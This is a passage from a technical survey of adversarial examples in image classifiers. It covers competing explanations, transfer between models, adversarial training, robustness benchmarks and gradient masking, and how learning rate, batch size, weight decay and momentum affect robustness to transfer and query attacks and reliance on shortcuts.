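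The linear explanation implies that more nonlinear networks resist small perturbations better. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested the explanation's central assumption with a method that finds every point on a line between two images where the network switches from one affine function to another, and rejected it on several networks. Contrary to what the explanation implies, networks trained with DiffAI, a method for making networks provably robust, were also less nonlinear than ordinary ones.

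Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect on a network's output, even if the network isn't exactly linear. But this accumulation doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people cannot see.

### Too little data, or a badly shaped boundary

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, sometimes into choosing the same wrong class, even when the networks were trained on different images. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that overfitting alone doesn't easily explain this. If the networks' predictions between training images were arbitrary, their errors should differ from network to network.

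Even a very large training set may not solve the problem. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million new ones. Yet its decision boundary was an ellipsoid with most of its axes the wrong length, so some points on each sphere lay on the wrong side of it.

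Suppose the network computes $\sum_i \alpha_i x_i^2$ in 500 dimensions and predicts "outer sphere" if the sum exceeds 1. Half of the $\alpha_i$ are 1.2 and half are 0.4. A random point spreads its length over all the dimensions, so the sum depends almost entirely on the average $\alpha_i$, which is 0.8. It is about 0.8 for inner points and 1.35 for outer ones, and the network is practically always right. But the sum is 1.2 for an inner point that lies exactly on an axis with $\alpha_i = 1.2$, and 0.68 for an outer point on an axis with $\alpha_i = 0.4$, so the network misclassifies both. Random sampling would almost never produce such points, but an attacker can search for them.

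The spheres show that a classifier with a near-perfect test score can still make errors that an attacker can find. But they are artificial data, so they don't show which features networks use to classify photographs.

### Predictive patterns that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks pick up faint patterns that really do predict the label. With two classes, $y = \pm 1$, they call a feature $\phi$ useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if permitted alterations can reverse the correlation:

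$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\phi(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

Suppose a fine stripe pattern is one level brighter than its surroundings in cat pictures and one level darker in dog pictures. The pattern predicts the label perfectly, so the classifier will learn to use it. An attacker who may change each pixel value by up to 8 levels can easily reverse it. Unlike the grass behind a cow, such a pattern could predict the label in every ordinary picture, so even a test set from a new source may not expose the problem.

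To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked completely mislabelled. They chose a new class for each image, altered the image slightly so that a standard network predicted that class, and relabelled it to match. An image labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
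|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, same new class for every image of an old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the new network could reach 63.3% only if the alterations contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the new class.

One objection is that the alterations might also add a little visible evidence, such as a faint ear. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small amount of the accuracy in the random version. Leakage can't easily explain the accuracy in the last row. If all dogs are labelled "cat", a network that relies on a dog's visible shape will call ordinary dogs cats, which lowers its score. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated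 the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy for the random version and 33.4% for the fixed one.

### Errors peculiar to one network

Preetum Nakkiran replied that some adversarial examples involve no such patterns. He made examples that fooled one network but not others trained the same way. A network trained on these examples with their new labels did not learn to classify ordinary images. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy was 11.3% for random labels and 7.8% for fixed ones, both close to guessing.

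They call such examples adversarial bugs and measured how common they are. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in the random seed. If an alteration fooled the attacked network but barely changed the average output of the other four, they counted it as a bug. These are the results for a ResNet-50 with standard training on CIFAR-10:

| Largest change per value | Accuracy under attack | Share of successful attacks that barely affected the other networks |
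|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

So bugs account for most of the weakest successful attacks, while almost all attacks at the usual limit change something that the other networks also respond to. Bugs are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, mirrored, rotated and recoloured examples built to fool only one network, about 86% went back to their original class, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's class about 95% of the time.

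The measure assumes that networks with different seeds learn much the same features. Crawford and colleagues also expect the two kinds of example to lie on a spectrum. Still, both sides of the earlier dispute seem to have been right about some examples.

### Features that share directions

Two recent papers look for a mechanism inside the network. ResNet-18 computes ImageNet's 1,000 logits from only 512 numbers, so the directions that represent the classes can't all be perpendicular. Researchers use the term superposition for storing more features than there are dimensions. To read feature $j$, the network projects its internal values $h$ onto the direction $v_j$, and picks up some of the other features too:

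$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, (v_j \cdot v_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. Say the cat direction overlaps by 0.1 with 50 unrelated features. An ordinary picture activates few of them, so the interference is small. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.2 adds $50 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 1$ to the cat reading without adding anything cat-like.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on small artificial networks for which they could calculate the best attack. The attacks they found by following gradients pointed close to the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. When a network had enough dimensions for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

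The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues compressed the last features of a vision transformer into a few dimensions, then compared an attack's predicted side effects on the other classes with its actual side effects. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions but 0.16 with ten, one for each class. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

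In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) consider superposition a possible main cause of adversarial examples. In their toy networks, more superposition made attacks more damaging, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, they could test only the second effect, and did so indirectly by measuring how well another network could reconstruct ResNet-18's internal values from a small number of features. Reconstruction worked better for robust networks, as expected if they have less superposition. Nobody has yet directly reduced superposition in a full-sized classifier to see whether the adversarial examples disappear.

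These explanations are partly compatible. Small changes can add up across many input dimensions, training makes classifiers respond to faint patterns that help predict the class, and superposition may give an attacker more ways to reach the same logits.

### Why attacks transfer between models

According to *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021), Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial examples occupy contiguous regions along the direction of the attack, so two networks with roughly similar boundaries can share large regions of error. If the examples sat in tiny isolated pockets, a different network would rarely share them, and transfer attacks would mostly fail.

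Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of adversarial examples between models to shared non-robust features. They trained five architectures on images that had been altered using a ResNet-50 and relabeled by a fixed rule. The architectures that learned most from these images were also, when trained on ordinary data, fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. One would expect this if some architectures are better than others at picking up the faint patterns that the ResNet-50 uses.

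In the artificial networks of Stevinson and colleagues, how often attacks transferred from one network to another depended on the data. The networks all had the same architecture and differed only in their random seeds. When the input features varied independently, each network arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. The share rose to 33% when features came in correlated pairs, and to 98% when correlations linked all the features. For attacks to transfer, the structure of the data had to push the networks towards the same arrangement, since sharing an architecture was not enough.

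If this holds for photographs, a developer who trains on a public dataset gains little by keeping the weights secret, because an attacker can train a surrogate on the same images. A new seed or a different architecture is also weak protection if both networks learn the same patterns. Starting from popular pretrained weights probably increases the risk, since the attacker can download them too. Training settings such as the learning rate also affect how often transfer attacks succeed.

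### Training on worst-case images

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which replaces each training image with the most damaging version within the limit:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big]$$

The attacker solves for the inner maximum, and the developer solves for the outer minimum over the weights $\theta$. In a linear model, the worst perturbation always reduces the correct class's lead by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. In the earlier example, an image is safe only if the lead exceeds 4.7. Training can increase the lead or reduce the sum of the absolute weights, so it drops weights on pixels that do little to help identify the class.

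For a neural network, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. Most developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the gradient sign step with a smaller step size $\alpha$:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

If a step moves a value outside the permitted range, the projection $\Pi$ sets it to the nearest edge of that range. With a limit of 8 levels and steps of 2, a value can reach the limit after four steps, and later steps can move it back if the slope has changed.

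Adversarially trained networks seem to rely on features closer to those that people use. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a study in which Guy Gaziv and colleagues altered photographs to change these networks' predictions. The alterations had an $\ell_2$ size of up to 30, compared with a typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet pictures. People who saw the altered photographs for up to 0.8 seconds often changed their answers too, whereas random changes of size 30 had no effect on their answers.

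### The current records and what they cost

The public leaderboard RobustBench tests defended networks with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of the leaderboard's adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. This table gives the most robust network in each category. The last column gives the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, across all networks in the category whose exact architecture also has a published score with ordinary training.

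| Images | Limit | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same network | Average clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 75.28% | 93.6% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 ($\ell_2$) | 87.28% | 95.51% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 44.78% | 75.13% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.5 |

The best CIFAR-10 network still misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack, and it classifies roughly three quarters of those correctly when they are unaltered. The record accuracy on ImageNet is for perturbations of at most 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit, and would be lower at 8/255.

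Progress on CIFAR-10 has been steady but slow. RobustBench's documentation lists a 2019 network with 59.53% robust accuracy, and *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing, lists a 2023 network with 70.69%. All four record holders date from 2024, and the leaderboard had no newer networks as of July 2026, so it may not reflect the best unpublished or unsubmitted work.

The loss of clean accuracy is only an estimate because the scores for ordinary networks come from different publications. For ImageNet, Bunzel used PyTorch's older weights. Networks trained with the newer recipes score higher, so the loss compared with a modern ordinary network is probably larger than 8.5 points.

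Researchers disagree on whether making a classifier robust must reduce its accuracy. If a faint pattern predicts the label, a network that ignores it loses useful information. But Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial problem in which standard training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, although a perfectly accurate and robust one exists. In the early MNIST experiments, adversarial training lowered the error rate on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

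Adversarial training with ten PGD steps needs ten forward and backward passes through the network before the usual training pass, so it takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Robust classification also generally requires larger networks. Testing takes a lot of computation too. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) notes that generating one adversarial example takes dozens of passes, and its experiments used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images to save computation.

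### Why published defences have often failed

Many defences stopped the attacks used in their original evaluations but not attacks designed to break them. A common reason is gradient masking, in which the defence hides the gradient that attacks follow but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before the network processes it. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't alter the rounded value, so the gradient is zero, PGD has no direction to follow, and the measured robust accuracy looks high. But an attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient, or use a surrogate model that doesn't round.

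AutoAttack reduces this problem by combining several attacks, including Square Attack, which queries the model and needs no gradients. When researchers used AutoAttack to retest published defences, almost all were less robust than their developers had reported. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is still the leaderboard's standard tool.

Before the main test, *Auto-ART* checks for masked gradients by comparing white-box and black-box attacks. The white-box attacker has more information, so if the black-box attack works better, masked gradients are probably hindering the white-box attack.

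Training against a weak attack can also give a false sense of security. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared one-step and ten-step adversarial training on CIFAR-100. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was almost equal, at 22.7% with one-step training and 23.8% with ten-step training. At 32/255, it was 0% with one-step training and 4.1% with ten-step training.

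Even AutoAttack can overstate robustness, because its procedure is fixed and a developer can tune a defence to pass it. An attacker who knows the defence can write a new attack for it, as happened with the defences against image-scaling attacks. The leaderboard therefore also accepts results from attacks built for a specific defence.

### Robustness to other changes

The protection from adversarial training drops quickly when perturbations exceed the limit used in training. Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 87.8% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 61.6% under attack at 8/255, but only 14.2% at 16/255.

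Robustness under one measure of perturbation size may not carry over to another, because each can allow changes that the other forbids. An $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 allows one value to change by 127 levels, which an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8 levels forbids. Conversely, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives an $\ell_2$ size of 1.7, more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit. *Auto-ART* therefore tests each network with several norms and argues that using a single norm hides worst-case failures.

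Most natural shifts are much larger than these limits. Moving a cow from grass to sand changes thousands of pixels by far more than 8 levels, so the training objective does not cover it. Adversarial training may not help with smaller natural changes either, and it made most of the SysNoise processing mismatches more harmful.

If adversarially trained networks follow the ImageNetV2 trend line, which has a slope of 1.11, a network that loses 8.5 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet would lose about 9.4 points on new, unperturbed photographs.

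## Learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size

Developers usually choose hyperparameters for accuracy and speed, but these choices also affect robustness. Lowering the learning rate, for example, can make a network much harder to fool with a transfer attack but easier to fool with a query attack.

### What each setting does in an update

In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the most widely used training method, the computer makes three calculations at every step $t$:

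$$g_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_\theta\, \ell_i(\theta_t) + \lambda\theta_t, \qquad v_t = \mu v_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta v_t$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\ell_i$ for the loss on image $i$ of the batch. The batch size $B$ is the number of images whose losses are averaged. Weight decay $\lambda$ pushes every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. Momentum $\mu$ carries over part of the previous movement, called the velocity $v$. The learning rate $\eta$ scales the resulting change.

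Suppose a weight is 2, its average gradient is 0.5 and its previous velocity is 0.3. With a common learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$, weight decay of $\lambda = 0.0005$ and momentum of $\mu = 0.9$, weight decay raises the gradient to 0.501. The new velocity is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.501 = 0.771, and the weight falls to about 1.923.

These settings can partly replace one another. If the gradient stays the same from step to step, a momentum of 0.9 builds the velocity up to ten times the gradient, and 0.99 to a hundred times, which has much the same effect as raising the learning rate. A larger batch often acts like a lower learning rate, because each epoch has fewer steps. With 40,000 training images, an epoch takes 313 steps at a batch size of 128 but only 20 at 2,048. The larger batch also cuts the random part of the gradient to a quarter of its size.

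### How the learning rate limits sharpness

Many sets of weights fit the training images, and the learning rate affects which set training finds. Researchers call this effect implicit regularisation because it comes from the training procedure rather than from a term in the loss.

The best-studied example concerns sharpness, or how strongly the loss curves as the weights change. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most.

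Suppose the loss near a minimum is $\frac{1}{2}aw^2$ for a single weight $w$. The gradient is $aw$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ and no momentum multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta a$. With $a = 20$ and $\eta = 0.09$, the factor is −0.8, so $w$ changes sign at each step but gets closer to the minimum. With $\eta = 0.11$, the factor is −1.2, and $w$ gets farther from the minimum at each step. Training is stable only if the curvature $a$ is below $2/\eta$.

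This proof covers quadratic losses and full-batch descent, in which every step uses all the training images. A neural network's loss isn't quadratic, so only experiments could show whether the same limit matters there. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness usually rises during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$, then stays near that value while the loss keeps falling unevenly. In one run with $\eta = 0.01$, sharpness rose to 200. In another, they lowered the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after sharpness had levelled off, and sharpness immediately began to rise again.

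The limit only matters if sharpness would otherwise exceed it. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228, so a limit of 20,000 would have made no difference. They did not know why sharpness rises. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness tends to drop at the end of training, because the loss has little curvature once the network is very confident.

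Most training uses small batches, for which full-batch sharpness usually stays below $2/\eta$. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity settles at $2/\eta$ instead:

$$\text{batch sharpness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_B\big[\nabla L_B^\top\, H_B\, \nabla L_B\big]}{\mathbb{E}_B\big[\|\nabla L_B\|^2\big]}$$

Here $L_B$ is the loss on one batch and $H_B$ is its Hessian. The ratio gives the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. Andreyev and Beneventano proved that, on a locally quadratic loss, training becomes unstable when this ratio exceeds $2/\eta$. The evidence that real training reaches this level is empirical and comes from several architectures trained on parts of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Full-batch sharpness settled below $2/\eta$, and lower still with smaller batches. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026)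 offers an explanation for this gap.

For full-batch descent on a quadratic loss, momentum raises the limit to $(2 + 2\mu)/\eta$, which is almost twice as high when momentum is 0.9. But the effect of momentum also depends on the batch size, according to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), so developers can't apply this formula directly to small-batch training.

### From the weights to the image

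Sharpness measures a network's sensitivity to changes in its weights, but an attacker changes the image. The two kinds of change are related because the network's first layer multiplies weights by pixel values, so changing either one changes the product.

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, used this fact to prove a bound on how steeply the output $f$ changes with the image:

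$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\min_i \|x_i\|^2}\; T$$

where $W_1$ contains the first layer's weights and $T$ is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The proof requires a network with a single output, trained with squared error, that fits every training example perfectly. In experiments with a fully connected network on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, sensitivity to the weights and sensitivity to the image were strongly correlated. High learning rates and small batches tended to lower both.

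The bound can also be far too loose to be useful. For the two-weight network $f = w_2 \max(0, w_1 x)$, when $x$ and both weights equal 1, the squared slope is 1, $T$ is 2 and the bound is 2. Changing $w_1$ to 10 and $w_2$ to 0.1 leaves the function unchanged but raises $T$ to 100.01 and the bound to 10,001. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) discusses this problem and argues that sharpness means little unless one also considers which function the network has learned.

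Flatness, the opposite of sharpness, offers limited protection even when measured in a way that avoids the rescaling problem. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* that it implies local but not global robustness, so a network may resist very small alterations and still fail on somewhat larger ones.

These proofs don't establish that a lower learning rate increases curvature with respect to the image, but Zimmer and Karame (2025) measured this directly in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*. They estimated the largest curvature around 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that it tended to rise as the learning rate fell. They call a network smooth if it has low curvature around its inputs.

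### Opposite effects on transfer and query attacks

Zimmer and Karame then tested whether these differences affect attacks. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs, changing one hyperparameter at a time. The defaults were the settings in the update example above, with a batch size of 128. The learning rate gradually decreased during each run, so the rates below are starting values.

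The attacks on each network used 1,000 test images and could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The transfer attack used ten surrogates with various architectures, all trained with default settings. The query attack was Square Attack, which uses the target's output scores and was limited to 500 queries.

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
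|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |

Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack by 48 points, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and halved accuracy under the query attack. Reducing it only to 0.01 had almost no benefit.

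The effect on query attacks fits the smoothness explanation. Let $c$ be the increase in loss needed to change the prediction, $s$ the slope of the loss at the image and $\sigma$ its largest curvature there. By a result from earlier research, the smallest successful alteration has a size of at least

$$\frac{c}{s} - \frac{2\sigma c^2}{s^3}$$

With $c = 1$ and $s = 2$, this minimum is 0.475 if the curvature is 0.1 and 0.25 if the curvature is 1. An attacker may therefore be able to fool a less smooth network with a smaller change to the image.

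A transfer attack depends on whether the surrogate and target models respond to the same input changes. A small step along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss in proportion to the size of the target's gradient times the cosine similarity of the two gradients. Zimmer and Karame compared a surrogate trained at a learning rate of 0.1 with targets trained at different rates. The median similarity was about 0.25 for targets trained at high rates and approached zero for those trained at low rates. If a low-rate target's gradient were twice as large as a high-rate target's, but the similarity were 0.05 instead of 0.25, the attack would raise the low-rate target's loss only 40% as much.

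Their theoretical argument for transfer attacks is weaker. It relies on an upper bound on the chance that an attack transfers, to which the target contributes the term

$$\frac{\xi}{L_{\min} - \varepsilon G\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \sigma\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\xi$ is the target's average loss, $L_{\min}$ the smallest loss for a wrong label, $\varepsilon$ the size of the alteration, $G$ a limit on the slope, and $S$ the largest gradient similarity. Zimmer and Karame conclude that the bound falls when the target becomes less smooth. But a higher curvature $\sigma$ makes the denominator smaller, which raises the bound if everything else stays the same. Only a large enough drop in similarity could lower it. The case for low learning rates therefore rests on the experiments.

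The query results also depend on the small number of queries. When Crawford and colleagues attacked the ordinary ResNet-50 with full knowledge of its weights, at the same limit of 8/255, it kept less than 1% accuracy. The 26% in the table is probably higher because an attacker can learn little from 500 queries, and an attacker who made more queries would do better.

### Batch size, weight decay and momentum

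The other three settings had less consistent effects on single networks. These are some of the results, with all other settings at their defaults:

| Setting | Value | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 32 | 94% | 0% | 36% |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 93% | 12% | 36% |
| Batch size | 2,048 | 91% | 27% | 28% |
| Weight decay | 0.000004 | 87% | 41% | 26% |
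| Weight decay | 0.002 | 93% | 0% | 33% |
| Weight decay | 0.01 | 79% | 11% | 16% |
| Momentum | 0.8 | 95% | 0% | 28% |
| Momentum | 0.99 | 84% | 4% | 17% |

Like a low learning rate, very large batches and very weak weight decay each made transfer attacks less successful. Momentum had little effect until it reached 0.99, where it lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under the query attack.

Small differences in these results mean little. All four of Zimmer and Karame's experiments include the default settings, but accuracy under the query attack with those settings was 26%, 28%, 29% and 34%, even though each figure is an average of three runs. The transfer results for weight decay are also erratic, with accuracy of 27% at 0.000002, 41% at 0.000004 and 18% at 0.000008. The large changes with the learning rate are more convincing because they continue over many neighbouring values.

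### Ensembles and ImageNet

An ensemble combines several networks, here by averaging their logits. In some ensembles, Zimmer and Karame trained all the networks on the same images but started them from different random weights. In others, they trained each network on a separate part of the images.

| Classifier | Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
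| Seven networks, same images | 0.0001 | 87% | 52% | 28% |
| Seven networks, same images | 0.1 | 96% | 0% | 40% |
| Seven networks, separate images | 0.0001 | 65% | 61% | 20% |
| Seven networks, separate images | 0.1 | 86% | 63% | 41% |

Combining networks trained on the same images helped against query attacks but gave no protection against transfer attacks at the default learning rate. Splitting the images among the networks protected against transfer attacks, but clean accuracy was nine points lower than with a single network. Zimmer and Karame attribute the protection to greater differences between the networks and to the sharper minima they reach with less data.

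The split could hurt small groups, although the experiment did not measure this. If Waterbirds were split among seven networks, each would train on only about eight of the 56 waterbirds on land. Splitting the data unevenly, so that each network trained on a different mix of classes, usually lowered clean accuracy a little more than an even split did.

On ImageNet, the trends were in the same direction, but the trade-off was much worse. Lowering a single network's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20%, but reduced clean accuracy from 69% to 47% and accuracy under the query attack from 34% to 12%. The low-rate network may have needed more than the 90 training epochs allowed. Zimmer and Karame varied only the learning rate on ImageNet, so the effects of the other settings there remain unknown.

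### Searching for a compromise

Since the settings interact, Zimmer and Karame also searched over all four at once. They used NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly selects good candidates and varies them. It tried 100 combinations and looked for high clean accuracy together with a high value for the lower of the two robust accuracies. Zimmer and Karame compared the best result with JPEG compression of each input and with adversarial training:

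| Single network | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the one-at-a-time experiments | 92% | 8% | 28% |
| Best settings from the search | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| JPEG compression | 85% | 35% | 30% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Adversarial training was clearly stronger, with nearly the same clean accuracy. The search improved accuracy under the query attack by only two points, which is less than the variation between repeated runs at the default settings.

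The best settings combined a learning rate of 0.129, slightly above the default, with a batch size of 1,024 and a weight decay of only 0.00002. As a result, the ratio of learning rate to batch size was about a sixth of its default value, and the product of learning rate and weight decay was about an eighteenth. According to Zimmer and Karame, earlier research links a low ratio to sharper minima and the product to a form of regularisation. A developer can therefore get the effect of a low learning rate by raising the batch size and lowering the weight decay instead.

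The main advantage of tuning is that it requires less computation. Networks with the recommended settings trained for an average of 41 epochs, compared with 186 for the defaults, while adversarial training can take up to 40 hours per network on a graphics processor. However, the search for settings required training 100 candidates, so the saving is largest when reusing settings that others have already found.

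### Attackers who copy the settings

The transfer results depend on surrogates trained with default settings. An attacker who suspects the target has a low learning rate could train surrogates with the same rate or a mixture of rates. Zimmer and Karame did not test this, so it is unclear how much of the 48-point gain would remain.

The gain would probably be smaller. If networks trained at low learning rates share patterns that default networks don't use, a surrogate trained with the target's settings would have gradients closer to the target's. The attacker may not need to know the exact settings either, since an attack that works on surrogates with several learning rates may also work on a target with a different one.

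But networks trained at low learning rates might also differ from one another. If each converges to its own sharp minimum, adversarial examples from a low-rate surrogate might transfer to a low-rate target no better than those from a surrogate trained at the default rate. Attackers already tend to prefer smooth surrogates because their adversarial examples transfer well. Matching the target's settings would make the surrogate less smooth, which could cancel some of the benefit of matching.

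In Zimmer and Karame's query experiments, Square Attack reduced the low-rate target's accuracy from 83% to 13%, so the target still has many adversarial examples within the limit. The low learning rate mainly makes them harder to find with a default surrogate. In this respect it resembles gradient masking.

A fair test would train one group of surrogates with the target's settings and another with a range of settings, then report the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks. Until someone does this, developers should treat the 48% as protection against an attacker who uses standard models and doesn't adapt.

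### Large learning rates and shortcuts

A low learning rate can also make a network rely more on shortcuts. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on datasets where an easy cue usually agreed with the label. In one, the colour of a handwritten digit matched its class in 97.5% of the training images. In another, each picture joined a photograph to a digit, and the digit usually predicted the photograph's class. In the test images, the cue no longer predicted the label.

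The networks trained until they classified every training image correctly, usually with a constant learning rate. This table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across the rates tried:

| Task | Network | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Coloured digits | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Coloured digits | ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
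| Photograph joined to a digit | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA portraits, worst group | Swin-Tiny transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. All the networks in the coloured-digit experiments learned the training images perfectly, so training accuracy could not have shown this difference. The learning rate mattered most for the larger networks on the coloured digits.

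Barsbey and colleagues suggest that large learning rates work by making the network confidently wrong early in training. Networks tend to learn the easy cue first. Large steps then make the logits grow quickly, and confident mistakes produce a very high cross-entropy loss.

Suppose a batch has 95 images of cows and camels on their usual backgrounds and 5 on unusual ones, and the network classifies them by background. If the gap between the two logits is 1, each usual image has a loss of 0.31 and each unusual one 1.31, so the unusual images contribute 18% of the total. If the gap is 5, the losses are 0.007 and 5.007, and the unusual images contribute about 98%. Training then concentrates on the unusual images, much as it would if a developer had given them more weight, but no group labels are needed.

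Barsbey and colleagues proved that this ratio grows without limit as the logits grow, provided the network predicts by the shortcut. They did not prove that a large learning rate must lead the network away from the shortcut. In support of their explanation, they found that networks performed better on the test images if the exceptions had made up a larger share of the loss at some point in training. They acknowledge that the explanation is far from complete.

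Settings other than the learning rate can produce similar gains. When Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the coloured digits, the best accuracy was 92.2% when they varied the learning rate, 91.2% for momentum, 90.3% for batch size and 89.7% for a penalty on large weights (equivalent to weight decay). Combining a high learning rate with that penalty raised accuracy to 94.3%. The researchers prefer large learning rates partly because these also produced networks that lost less accuracy when pruned.

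The effect may extend to ordinary datasets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained at higher learning rates appeared to respond less to backgrounds, according to a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. Results on ImageNet were similar. Such methods give only indirect evidence, but the results are consistent with the experiments in which the shortcut was known.

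### Choosing one learning rate

Most of this evidence favours a fairly high learning rate for someone who has to choose just one. Clean accuracy, resistance to shortcuts and accuracy under query attacks all tended to improve as the rate rose, at least up to a point. Only protection from transfer attacks improved at low rates, and an attacker with better surrogates might remove that protection. A developer worried about transfer attacks would probably be better off keeping the high rate and using adversarial training.

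This conclusion combines separate experiments. Barsbey and colleagues did not measure transfer or query attacks, and Zimmer and Karame did not measure reliance on shortcuts. A network trained to resist one problem may not resist the other.

A learning rate that is high for one network can also be far too low or too high for another. The ResNet experiments often used rates around 0.1, but the highest rate in the transformer experiment on CelebA was 0.0001. That experiment used a different training algorithm, AdamW, and started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Developers therefore need to test a range of rates on their own system.

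The learning rate may not need to stay high throughout training. Barsbey and colleagues started training a CIFAR-10 network at a rate of 0.1 and later lowered it to 0.001. The first 1,000 steps at the high rate gave nearly the full gain in test accuracy. It is not known whether such a schedule also changes how well transfer attacks work.

### Stopping time and weight decay in adversarial training

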